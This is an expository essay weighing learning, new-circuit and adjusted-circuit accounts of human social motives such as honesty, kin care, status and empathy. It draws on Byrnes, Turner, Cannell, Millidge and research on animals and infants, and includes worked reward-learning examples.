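# Can Conserved Drives and a Larger Learned World Model Produce Human-Specific Social Motives?

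## The question and the ideas it rests on

People often return lost wallets, even strangers' wallets that nobody saw them find. Actual return rates are about twice as high as people expect, according to the University of Oxford's (2025) summary of that year's World Happiness Report. Suppose someone finds a wallet on an empty street and drops it, cash included, through the owner's letterbox without leaving a name. The finder gives up the cash and ten minutes, and gets no food, warmth or safety in return. Nobody can praise the finder either, because nobody knows who returned the wallet. Yet the finder still preferred returning it to keeping it. Where did that motive come from?

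Humans share many social motives with other mammals, but they seem to care more than other animals do about their reputation, fairness and strangers they will never meet. On one account, these motives need no new inborn mechanisms, because the reward signals that make food good and pain bad, inherited from distant ancestors, act on a much richer learned model of the world. On the opposing account, evolution had to add inborn circuits or alter old ones. The answer also matters for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and acquire its motives by algorithms similar to the brain's. Its designers would have to choose its rewards and would want to know whether rewards worked out from mice and monkeys are enough to make it care about people.

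### A brain in two parts

Four brain regions matter most here. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, which handles perception, language and planning. The striatum lies beneath it and helps the brain learn which situations and actions lead to reward. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, body temperature, sex and the release of hormones. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and many reflexes.

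In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, sorts these regions into two groups. His "Learning Subsystem" includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts life with random settings and gets all its content from experience. His "Steering Subsystem" includes the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller areas, and the genes specify its logic. It contains the innate drives, which are reactions or rewards that the genes lay down, such as pain being bad or food being good when one is hungry. It sends the Learning Subsystem a reward signal, a number that represents how good or bad the present moment is.

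In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), Byrnes estimates that the learning areas make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He claims that their outputs initially help a newborn no more often than chance. This is a strong claim, but it is weaker than "the mind is a blank slate" because genes still fix the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which different areas learn.

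Two of his examples show how innate circuits and learning divide the work. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird, and it connects directly to another that makes them run, so they don't need to learn the response. The other example is an imaginary bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but doesn't specify how to sing one. The bird's learning areas work that out by trial and error. The resulting song is innate in one sense and learned in another, and much of the argument about human motives depends on how many of them resemble that song.

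The cortex mainly produces a learned world model, the concepts and predictions that a brain builds from experience. The model includes concepts such as "wallet", "owner" and "theft". No gene can refer to a wallet, so anyone who thinks an inborn reward responds to such concepts has to explain how the brain links the reward to them. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

Not all neuroscientists accept this picture. In the web version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the division "rock-solid in my mind", but he is unsure how many of his colleagues agree, since few of them frame the question as he does. He thinks the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly would probably agree. He lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex has inborn, specialised modules, among those who would probably disagree.

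Brain scans of infants have not yet settled this. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) reports that three cortical regions already respond more to scenes than to other images within the first nine months, even in babies who cannot yet crawl. This seems to support inborn modules, but the evidence on faces points the other way. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* found no reliable face-selective responses at three to four months, though they were robust by six to eight. Newborn macaques also lack cortical face areas and need experience of faces to develop them, according to the review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*. Yet newborn primates already prefer to look at face-like images. An inborn face detector outside the cortex would produce this combination if it trained a cortex with no inborn knowledge of faces. The scene result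 does not refute that explanation, because even a three-month-old has had, by Byrnes's count, about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

Research on cell types gives Byrnes's theory some indirect support. Adam Marblestone, who explained the theory to general readers in Asterisk, cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if most of the detailed genetic instructions were for those regions. The study does not identify the instructions, and Marblestone describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

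### How a neutral thing acquires value

If the Learning Subsystem starts out indifferent to wallets, it needs some way to stop being indifferent. The simplest rule that psychologists have proposed is

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the learned value of a cue, meaning the reward the brain has learned to predict when the cue appears, and r is the reward that actually arrives. The term in brackets, r − V, is the prediction error, which is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. The learning rate α, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how far one experience moves the prediction. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V.

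A dog hears a bell and then gets food. The food is worth r = 1, and α = 0.5. The dog has not yet learned to link the bell with food, so V starts at 0. After three pairings, the bell keeps ringing but the food stops.

| Trial | Reward r | V before | Error r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.438 |
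| 5 | 0 | 0.438 | −0.438 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.219 | −0.219 | 0.109 |

The bell gains value quickly at first, then more slowly as the food becomes less surprising. When the food stops coming, the bell gradually loses its value. Ivan Pavlov observed this in his conditioning experiments, and psychologists call it extinction.

There is good evidence that brains do something of this kind. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea from Pavlov to recordings that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in the 1990s. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, less when an expected reward failed to come, and no differently when a reward came exactly as predicted. These responses correspond to positive, negative and zero values of r − V. Steinberg and colleagues later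 provided causal evidence by activating dopamine neurons in rats, which produced learning where the lack of surprise would normally have prevented it. Researchers still fit the simple rule to data. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance*, a study of monkeys, started V at 0 in every session, counted a large reward as 1, and compared the resulting errors with measured dopamine.

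A dog's bell is only one step away from food. Human concerns are often many steps away from anything the hypothalamus rewards, and for those the rule needs an extension, known as temporal difference learning, in which a cue can also gain value from the next cue it predicts:

V(light) ← V(light) + α(r + γV(bell) − V(light))

The new symbol γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts value that comes later. Suppose that after trial 3, when the bell is worth 0.875, a light starts to come on before the bell. If γ = 0.9 and no food comes with the light, one trial raises the light's value from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875, or about 0.39. The light has become attractive even though food has never directly followed it. Money presumably gets some of its appeal this way, and a good reputation might too.

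The rule leaves out a lot. Edward Tolman and others showed that animals also learn how things are related when no reward is involved, so the world model can grow without r. The learning rate also varies. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to link a tone with sugar water, leaving 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 seconds for the other. The first group needed 94 pairings on average and the second fewer than nine, so both took about the same total training time. If anything similar holds for people, a child could learn a lot from a few well-spaced episodes of praise or disgrace, so the rarity of such lessons would not be enough reason to reject a learned origin for a motive.

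### Means and ends, behaviours and drives

Someone might want to return a wallet as a means, hoping for a finder's fee or fearing a hidden camera. They would lose interest if they learned there was no fee and no camera. Another person might want the owner to have the wallet back for its own sake, and would want this just as much without any further payoff.

This distinction nearly matches the equation, with ends as r and means as V. An innate drive supplies r, and extinction does not affect it, so a hungry animal never learns that food has stopped being good. A learned value fades unless it is occasionally reinforced. But it fades gradually, and until it does, the bell can attract a dog that is not thinking of food, much as an old habit of honesty can move a person who expects nothing from it. A learned value and an innate one may feel the same to the person acting on them. A single anonymous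 good deed is therefore weak evidence for an inborn motive. Decades of such deeds without any reward would be much better evidence, but the absence of any reward is very hard to establish. The finder may enjoy picturing the owner's relief, for example. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that enjoyment is itself an inborn reward or another learned value that has not yet faded.

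Inferring an innate drive from a behaviour carries a similar risk, because a behaviour can be specific to humans even when the drive behind it is not. Only humans bake bread, for example, but the hunger behind it is ancient and the knowledge of ovens is learned. In other cases the drive itself differs. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another, and Marblestone attributes this to different steering signals, since the learning parts of the two brains have largely the same structure. We cannot tell just by watching people return a stranger's wallet whether the behaviour comes from a drive we share with other animals, as with baking bread, or from one that differs between species, as with burying nuts.

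### Three views and what each predicts

According to the learning view, conserved drives, inherited with little change from ancestors we share with other animals, are enough once a richer learned world model is in place. A child learns that taking other people's things brings anger and that giving them back brings smiles and hugs. "Somebody else's property" acquires a value of its own, which still influences the adult in an empty street. *The Neural Basis of Cognitive Development* (1997) is a forerunner of this view. It describes the evolution of the mammalian cortex as a progression towards more flexible representation rather than an accumulation of innate, specialised circuits. This thesis is about how brains represent things, so one could accept all of it and still think that humans have new rewards. If the learning view is right, an animal that can grasp that others are watching it, or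 that it got less than its neighbour, should come to care about this wherever caring has been rewarded. Children should acquire each motive only after they have the concepts it needs and the experiences that reward it, and upbringing should make a large difference. Human brains should differ from ape brains mainly in the cortex and other learning areas, with much the same cell types and connections in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

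Defenders of the new-circuit view hold that human-specific social motives need inborn circuits that other animals lack. They expect to find apes that fully understand a social situation but remain unmoved by it. They expect the motives to appear early in children in every culture, before rewards could have taught them and even where adults do little to encourage them. They also expect the human brain to contain a group of cells or a pathway with no counterpart in chimpanzees. An evolutionary psychologist of the Cosmides and Tooby school might look for this circuit in the cortex, but anyone who accepts Byrnes's division has to place it in the Steering Subsystem.

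On the adjusted-circuit view, the circuits are old, but their strengths, triggers or connections changed in the human line. Other animals should then have the same motives in a weaker or narrower form, perhaps directed at offspring, mates and allies. As on the new-circuit view, children should show early signs of these motives, but the signs should resemble what young apes do and differ in intensity or in the range of people they extend to. The anatomical differences should be in quantity, such as more or fewer cells of a shared type, more of some receptor, or a thicker connection. C. Owen Lovejoy, Mary Ann Raghanti and their colleagues may have found such a difference. They measured neurotransmitters in brain samples from humans, apes and monkeys, and Scientific American reported that humans had markedly more dopamine activity in the striatum. This gives the adjusted-circuit view only limited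 support, because the striatum is a learning area on Byrnes's map, and extra dopamine there might change how people learn about everything without adjusting any particular social drive. The view is the hardest of the three to refute, since almost any difference of degree between humans and apes can be made to fit it.

Byrnes's division of the brain does not by itself favour any of the three views. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, however, he argues that social instincts arise from circuitry that genes hardwire into the hypothalamus and brainstem, which conflicts with the learning view. This does not commit him to the new-circuit view, because humans could share a hardwired circuit with mice.

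Nobody in this dispute thinks learning can work without innate drives, and the equation shows why. If V starts at 0 for everything and r is 0 on every trial, the error is always 0 and no value ever changes. A brain with a superb world model but no innate drives could know what a wallet is, whose it is and how its owner would feel on getting it back, yet have no preference about what to do next. Even the strongest version of the learning view must therefore assume that hunger, pain and probably some pleasure in warmth and touch are innate.

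## How specific an inborn social motive can be

Genes can build hunger because the body has sensors that detect a shortage of food. When food runs short, a group of cells in the hypothalamus becomes active, which, according to Byrnes, causes a sensation of hunger, rewards for getting food, lower fertility, slower growth and less sensitivity to pain. The body has no such sensor for social standing, yet people can badly crave the good opinion of others. If that craving is inborn, genes must have some way to tie a reward to being well regarded, and there is a serious argument that they have none.

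### From a piece of gossip to a feeling

Byrnes illustrates the symbol grounding problem with a piece of gossip. Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, and you feel a rush of pleasure. Your cortex turns the signals from your ear into words, and the words into a belief about what Xiu thinks of you. A particular set of cortical cells is now active, but nothing labels that set as good news. Byrnes compares the world model to an enormous list of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Yet the hypothalamus or brainstem somehow reacts to this set, and not to the very similar set that would encode Xiu thinking that Jun is cute.

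Direct wiring can't explain why news about Jun and Xiu is pleasing. Genes would have to connect the cells that represent the news to a pleasure circuit, but those cells acquired their meaning only after the listener met Jun and Xiu, and different cells represent the same news in another person's brain. Learning alone can't explain the pleasure either, because it needs a reward r, and it is unclear what produces r when the only input is a sentence.

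Defenders of the learning view can answer that gossip has only learned value, like a light that comes on before a bell the dog already associates with food. The problem is harder for anyone who thinks the pleasure of gossip is inborn.

### The argument from the genome

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes cannot build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about family, cheating on a partner, or someone's higher status. He compares the problem to that of an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody can say where in the network the concept will lie or how the network will encode it. So nobody can write a program in advance that counts how many trees the AI believes exist. Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle in the brain. They could build a circuit that responds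 to a cute face, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye lie in predictable places.

Cortical concepts may also lie in predictable places. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, considered this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever feels strongly that evolution built in the desire for good social standing, but he finds it mysterious how. A pleasant smell is a chemical, so genes can connect a smell sensor to dopamine neurons, but working out one's social standing takes a large part of the brain. He wondered whether genes might reward activity at fixed coordinates in the cortex, since its regions lie in mostly the same places from person to person. He then argued against this idea by pointing out that some children lose half of their brain to surgery, and all the usual regions end up in the remaining half. Patel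 and Turner both add that people born blind develop a different cortical layout but still care about other people.

These cases are good evidence against a fixed location in the cortex, but they are no evidence against an inborn circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, because such operations leave those areas in place.

Byrnes makes a similar argument with a comparison from machine learning. He considers source code that trains an image classifier, starting from random settings, on photographs that the programmer doesn't control. He says that no edit to this code could make the finished classifier confused about the tyres of a Toyota Camry specifically, because the code sets out how to learn and contains nothing about tyres. He first used the comparison against the idea that evolution made people ignorant of the purpose of laughter, and he rejects an innate goal of status for related reasons.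 He says that people obviously do come to want status, but that no genetic mechanism could be specific enough to make them want exactly that.

The comparison works better for Camry tyres than for status. High status comes with regularities that a simple detector might pick up, such as other people looking at someone or falling silent when that person talks, whereas a Camry's tyres are one arbitrary item among millions. The brainstem also has its own senses, which can label some of what the cortex perceives, while the programmer in the story can't supply labelled examples. And the genome may not be much like source code. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes it as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. That weakens the analogy, but it doesn't explain how genes could locate a concept.

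Turner initially estimated a less than 4% chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he raised his estimate to about 8% for access to several such mental events, then lowered it to 3% in August 2022. These are personal judgements and are not based on experiments.

If the genes can't specify most values, experience has to produce them. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope propose shard theory as an account of how this happens, and CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and certain contexts activate. Suppose someone sees a friend smile and the brain's reward centre becomes active. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many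 such episodes the person has a friendship shard, even though no gene had to locate the concept of friendship. The shard affects what they do when a friend is around or a visit is possible, but has little effect while they are doing their taxes.

*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) points out that this closely resembles conditioning. It also objects that shard theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make learned values less tied to the contexts where they arose. More importantly here, Turner's argument leaves open why the friend's smile activated the reward centre in the first place. If smiles have only learned value, shard theory is a version of the learning view, but if a brainstem circuit rewards the sight of a smile, people have an inborn social drive, though a very simple one.

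### Crude cues that train a concept

Goslings show how a crude inborn cue can become attached to something learned. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and follows it from then on. Byrnes has suggested a possible mechanism, without claiming that it is correct. In his proposal, a simple visual area in the midbrain detects something roughly mother-like. Each time it does, it sends a training signal to a predictor in the learning areas, which adjusts until it responds strongly to whatever the gosling is seeing. After the 16th hour, the training signal stops and the predictor keeps its settings permanently. A genetically specified connection carries the predictor's output to the brainstem, which can then reward the gosling for staying close to whatever activates the predictor.

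In this sketch, the genes supply a crude detector, a time window and a connection, and the gosling learns its mother's particular appearance from experience. A gosling without a mother may therefore attach itself to a boot or a box.

A month later, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone gave Patel a similar answer to Sutskever's puzzle, using Byrnes's theory and the example of spiders. The brainstem may make a person flinch at anything small and dark that skitters towards them, and a predictor in the amygdala learns to anticipate the flinch. Because the predictor takes its input from the whole world model, it can learn to respond to the word "spider", or to a remark that there is one on your back. Marblestone thinks that shame could work in the same way. He imagined the AI researcher Yann LeCun hearing him describe LeCun's ideas badly. Neither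 LeCun nor podcasts existed when the human brain evolved, but a predictor trained on crude signs of status could respond to the thought of him.

Marblestone can say what the crude sign is for spiders, but for status he says only that the brainstem has some "innate heuristics", which leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. Turner had raised this objection in the comments on his own essay, where the AI writer Jacob Cannell proposed much the same method under the name "proxy matching". Turner asked what the proxy for "someone is cheating me" could be, if it has to explain why people care so robustly about punishing cheats. He didn't count imprinting as an answer, because goslings imprint on something they can see.

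Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied that the cues needn't come from the eyes or ears. He argued that the circuits that regulate the body are much older than the cortex, and that the cortex learns to predict what they will do. On his account, just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon therefore triggers an evolutionarily old chemical fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but knew of no evidence that this mechanism gives the genes access to abstract concepts. Byrnes's own candidate for the missing social cue is a response in one's own brain that echoes what another person is feeling.

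### Kin detection, a worked example

Genetic relatedness is a very abstract social category. People can't see it directly, and they helped their relatives long before anyone knew about genes. It is important in evolution because helping a close relative can spread shared genes, and because children whose parents are close relatives are more often ill. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposes that the brain estimates relatedness from two simple cues.

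One cue of kinship is seeing your own mother care for a newborn. Only older siblings can have this cue, since younger ones weren't born when the older ones were babies. The other cue is how many years two children live together while their parents look after them. The brain combines the cues into a "kinship index" for each familiar person, and a higher index makes people more willing to help that person and less willing to have sex with them. When the first cue is present, the second should have little effect.

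Lieberman and her colleagues conclude that evolution must have specified the core cues that indicate a sibling, because a child couldn't learn them by association. A dog can learn that a bell means food because food follows the bell. But a child can't observe relatedness directly, so to check a cue against the truth, its brain would already have to know who its relatives were.

| Pair | Cue | Related? | Response the model implies |
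|---|---|---|---|
| A girl who saw her mother nurse her baby brother | Mother's care of a newborn | Yes | Strong, however long they live together |
| A boy who lived with his older sister for 16 years | Many years together | Yes | Strong |
| A boy whose older sister left home when he was three | Few years together | Yes | Weak |
| A boy who lived with an older stepsister for 16 years | Many years together | No | Strong |
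| Full siblings who grew up apart from birth | None | Yes | Little or none |

More than 600 people answered questions about their families, how much they helped each sibling, how disgusting they would find sex with that sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other siblings. When the newborn cue was missing, people who had spent more of their childhood living with a sibling reported more help and more disgust. When the cue was present, help and disgust were high regardless of years together. Among 128 pairs in which an older sibling rated a younger one, the newborn cue correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 after controlling for years together. Years together correlated with helping at 0.24, but at only 0.04 after controlling for the newborn cue.

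Living together is a less reliable sign of blood relation in families with adopted children or step-siblings. Years of living together predicted help and sexual aversion even towards siblings people believed were adopted or step-siblings. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) also concluded that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does. This would be expected if an inborn circuit reacts to a cue, such as living together, without access to the person's concept of a blood relative.

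The learning view can explain some of this, since children who share a home have more occasions when kindness is rewarded. The disgust is harder to explain. If years of pleasant company only added learned value, they should, if anything, make someone more attractive, but here they were associated with more generosity and less attraction.

The details are less certain, because the study is correlational and later work conflicts with parts of it. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total years siblings lived together mattered more than the age at which they started, whereas Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found signs of a sensitive period in men who lacked the newborn cue. Lieberman and colleagues also found that moral opposition to incest tracked the years people had spent with an opposite-sex sibling, but not with a same-sex sibling. *Fitness Costs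 Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016) found nearly the reverse in women, but had too little data to investigate why.

The newborn cue is also more complicated than it looks. Before a child's brain can react to "my mother is caring for a baby", it has to identify the mother, perhaps by something like imprinting, and a baby, perhaps by its face or cry. The brain can apparently detect quite an abstract category by chaining crude cues together, provided each cue was reliable in ancestral families. But none of this requires a circuit that is new in humans. Biologists have found kin-detection mechanisms in a variety of other species.

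### Specialised systems for cheats and animals

Kin detection is one of many proposed inborn social mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby (2013), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, argue that a general learner with a few rewards, such as food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain, could not behave in ways that served survival and reproduction. Success means something different in each part of life, so a good rule for choosing food is useless for choosing a mate. They also question whether such drives can explain why people help family or punish free riders. They think the brain tracks many specialised quantities for such purposes, including relative status.

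Their best-known evidence concerns cheating. Experimenters give people a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and ask which of four cards they would need to check for violations. With most rules, only 5 to 30% of people choose correctly. When the rule is a bargain and breaking it would be cheating, 65 to 80% choose correctly, even for a strange bargain such as cassava root in return for a facial tattoo. People do worse if the violation would be an honest mistake, if the violator would gain nothing, or if the situation makes cheating difficult. Children can detect cheats by the age of three or four. The Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, can also detect them.

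So people reliably develop a specialised skill, but the genes need not specify it. A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* suggests that an inborn tendency to look at faces would give a child plenty of social information, from which ordinary learning could build a cheat detector. Most children have also had plenty of experience of being treated unfairly by the age of four, such as having toys taken or losing their turn. Even an inborn skill at spotting cheats would not amount to a motive, because someone could have the skill and not mind cheating at all.

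Cosmides and Tooby describe an attention experiment by New and colleagues that deals better with the effects of practice. People tried to spot the difference between two nearly identical photographs. They noticed changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to vehicles, although city dwellers' safety depends far more on watching vehicles than animals. This favours an inborn bias towards animals. It doesn't show that the bias is in the cortex, since a brainstem circuit that drew the eyes to animals could train the cortex to monitor them.

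### Whether status is an exception

The rationalist writer Eli Tyre thinks that evolution made at least one abstract concept, social status, into a goal. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, he points out that people spend decades on careers that bring prestige by the standards of their own culture, which vary enormously. He contrasts this with heterosexual men's sexual preferences, which look like a list of visible features. Men don't find an attractive woman less attractive when they learn she is infertile. Tyre can't write a similar list for status, and people seek prestige even on internet forums, where they never see one another's faces.

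One reader objected that Tyre may have the order backwards. In this reader's view, human genes make people pursue various things, and people then call the result "status". Learning that grooming is a mark of status in some primates didn't make the reader want to be groomed. Byrnes replied that the reward starts with face-to-face meetings, in which somebody feels something about you, and then spreads to similar situations, including forums.

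Byrnes also points to people who stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them. This would be hard to explain if genes made status itself the goal. It is easier to explain if they specified a simpler reward that usually leads people to seek status but sometimes leads them toward other goals. Byrnes has the better case on this point. Prestige on a forum shows that a social motive can spread far from its original cue, which is a weaker conclusion than Tyre's.

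A new circuit would need only a simple cue. In the human lineage, evolution could have added a reward for a smile or a warm voice, so the argument from the genome is compatible with the new-circuit view as well as the other two. It counts only against a circuit that would have to recognise an abstract idea, such as "prestige", with no cue to train it.

Sutskever thinks that sophisticated social concerns evolved quite recently. Cosmides and Tooby observe that simple quantitative traits can change quickly, while natural selection takes thousands of years to build a complex system with many parts. Together, these points favour the adjusted-circuit view, but only slightly, because the human line has had millions of years to evolve since it split from the chimpanzee line.

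### Cannell's short list of drives

Cannell would also keep the list of inborn drives short, but his reason is that a powerful general learner needs little help. He thinks the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms, while the genes supply the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits. He accepts that hunger, thirst, pain and sex are innate, but thinks such drives switch off too quickly to train a whole brain, as hunger does after a meal. He explains most human behaviour by curiosity, empowerment and altruism.

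Curiosity rewards improvements in prediction. Empowerment rewards having an effect on the world, and Cannell defines it as maximising the mutual information between one's actions and what happens next:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action, S is the state of the world that follows, and H measures uncertainty in bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S left once the action is known. Suppose a baby cries half the time. If a parent comes after every cry and never otherwise, H(S) is 1 and H(S | A) is 0, so the baby's influence is 1 bit. If the parent comes half the time whatever the baby does, the influence is 0. If the parent comes after 90% of cries and 10% of silences, the influence is about 0.53 bits. A child with this drive would learn to cry when crying works, and later to talk, charm and bargain. Cannell regards status as little more than a measure of influence over other people,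 so he needs no special circuit to explain why people want it.

However, the formula doesn't distinguish between pleasing people and upsetting them. Someone who reliably angers people with insults has as much influence, by this measure, as someone who reliably amuses them with jokes. Cannell could answer that angry people will cooperate less in future, so being liked gives more influence in the long run. That would explain why people want a good reputation as a means to something else, but not why someone would return a wallet that nobody will ever connect with them.

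Other writers expect a much longer list. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes "an intricate scaffold of intermediate rewards", including instincts for social bonding and mimicry, and rewards for play and exploration. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

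Even Cannell's list includes a social item, altruism. He treats it as part of the brain's core machinery, probably with its own chemistry involving oxytocin, and describes it as mixing other people's goals into one's own. If he thought curiosity and empowerment alone could produce concern for others, he would have had no reason to list altruism separately.

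## Whether care for others arises as a by-product of learning

Altruism may not need to be a separate drive, as it is on Cannell's list. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that a brain with entirely selfish rewards will come to care about others as a side effect of how it learns the value of situations. Millidge calls the idea "pretty speculative". If it is right, a larger world model could make people care about more of the world without any change to the hypothalamus or brainstem, as the learning view requires.

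### How value could spill over

The reward signal is one number, or at most a few, while the cortex can represent far more situations than anyone will ever experience. The brain therefore has to estimate the reward of situations it has never encountered, including those it imagines when planning. Millidge calls the part that does this a learned reward model, and it corresponds roughly to V in the learning rule. Like any estimator of this kind, it gives similar values to similar situations.

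An efficient world model represents "me in pain" and "you in pain" as similar situations, using one concept of pain for whoever is suffering. A brain could keep two copies of every concept, one for itself and one for everyone else, but this would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. Millidge thinks this also explains mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do it. Because the concept is shared, some of the negative value that a child learns from its own pain attaches to other people's pain too. This is an error by the standard of the child's selfish rewards, but it makes the child want the other person's pain to stop.

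Understanding other people is separate from caring about them. A brain that predicts its surroundings well will learn to model other minds whatever its motives, because people are such an important part of those surroundings. A perfectly selfish agent could know exactly how others feel and use that knowledge against them. Millidge's argument is about the value attached to that knowledge. He thinks the error happens both in the dopamine system, where it makes people want to help, and in the amygdala, where it makes them wince.

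### Evidence from rats, and the effect of a larger model

If care comes from the basic design of the mammalian brain, nearly all mammals should show some of it. *Understanding social attachment* (2023), a review of research on bonding and prosocial behaviour, describes two experiments that fit this prediction. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food stopped pressing when the lever also gave a neighbouring rat a shock, and rhesus monkeys refused to pull a chain that fed them but shocked a companion. An inborn circuit that mammals inherited from a common ancestor would explain these results just as well.

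An experiment on past pain separates the two explanations a little better. In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* (2011), rats watched a cage-mate receive shocks to its feet. Those that had previously been shocked themselves froze, a typical sign of fear. Rats without that experience froze much less, and their response was not statistically significant. Spillover requires this difference, because an animal that has never been hurt has no learned value to extend to others. But a rat that has been shocked may also freeze out of fear for itself, because it expects to be next.

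Millidge also predicts more empathy for those who resemble oneself, because their states share more features with one's own. He points out that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species closely related to humans. Rats show a similar bias, but it seems to depend more on company than on resemblance. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) found that rats freed trapped strangers of their own strain but not strangers of another strain. After living with a single rat of the other strain, however, they freed strangers of that strain as well. Rats raised from birth with another strain also helped its members as adults. Millidge could reply that living with other rats teaches a rat to represent them as it represents itself, but company also brings warmth and play, ordinary rewards that the rat can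 associate with that strain.

The bias isn't universal. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* (2024) counts seven studies that looked at strain or familiarity, four of which found a difference. One set of experiments found that adolescent rats shared as much with outsiders as with their own group, while adults did not. Care would narrow with age like this if spillover came first and experience then removed it, although much else changes in a rat's brain as it grows up.

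The most important prediction for human motives is Millidge's suggestion that larger and more powerful models may lead to "more expansive empathic responses". Empathy might then grow with brain capacity, which would explain why humans, who have the richest world model of any animal, care about people they have never met. But he adds that a larger model may also draw finer distinctions, and the distinction between oneself and others is among the most useful for predicting one's own rewards. A larger model could therefore widen the spillover from oneself to others or eliminate it sooner.

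### Tofu, feta and a hug

Byrnes thinks that learning would eliminate any care for others that arose as its by-product. His *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) first compares two foods. Tofu and feta look alike, and people can pick up both with a fork, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu. Adults recognise them as different foods and form a separate opinion of each. He then compares eating tofu yourself with watching your friend Ahmed eat it. You are full after the first and still hungry after the second. The world model has to separate the two events to predict what happens next, so the brain can also learn to value them differently, and the missing reward when Ahmed eats pushes it to do so. The same applies to your own comfort and Ahmed's.

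Byrnes accepts that some spillover may happen at first. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But no pleasant touch follows, so the brain corrects its estimate, and Byrnes thinks the effect "doesn't even last five minutes".

The learning rule can produce both the spillover and its disappearance. Suppose a situation consists of features, and its value V is the sum of their weights. A hug I receive has the features "hug" and "me", and a hug you receive has the features "hug" and "you". After each event, the weight of every feature present changes by α(r − V), where r is my reward. The reward is 1 when I receive a hug and 0 when you do. All weights start at 0, and α is 0.5.

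| Event | Value expected | Error | Weight of "hug" | Weight of "me" | Weight of "you" | Value of your hug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I get a hug | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| You get a hug | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| I get a hug | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| You get a hug | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.313 | 0.625 | −0.313 | 0 |
| I get a hug | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.344 | 0.656 | −0.313 | 0.031 |
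| You get a hug | 0.031 | −0.031 | 0.328 | 0.656 | −0.328 | 0 |

After my first hug, yours is worth 0.5 to me, although I have never gained anything from one. Observing one of your hugs lowers that value to 0. Each further hug of mine raises it again, but by less each time, and it settles at 0. By then "hug" has a weight of about one third, "me" about two thirds and "you" about minus one third. Both situations still share the concept "hug", which still has positive value, but the negative weight on "you" cancels it. Byrnes likewise expects the overlap in meaning between one's own happiness and Ahmed's to last, and only the overlap in motivation to vanish.

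The result changes if learning stops whenever I watch someone else. My first hug sets the value I assign to yours at 0.5, and it stays there because I already expect exactly the reward my later hugs bring and I learn nothing from your hugs. Whether care can survive as a by-product of learning therefore depends on what the brain does with the prediction error when it sees someone else being happy.

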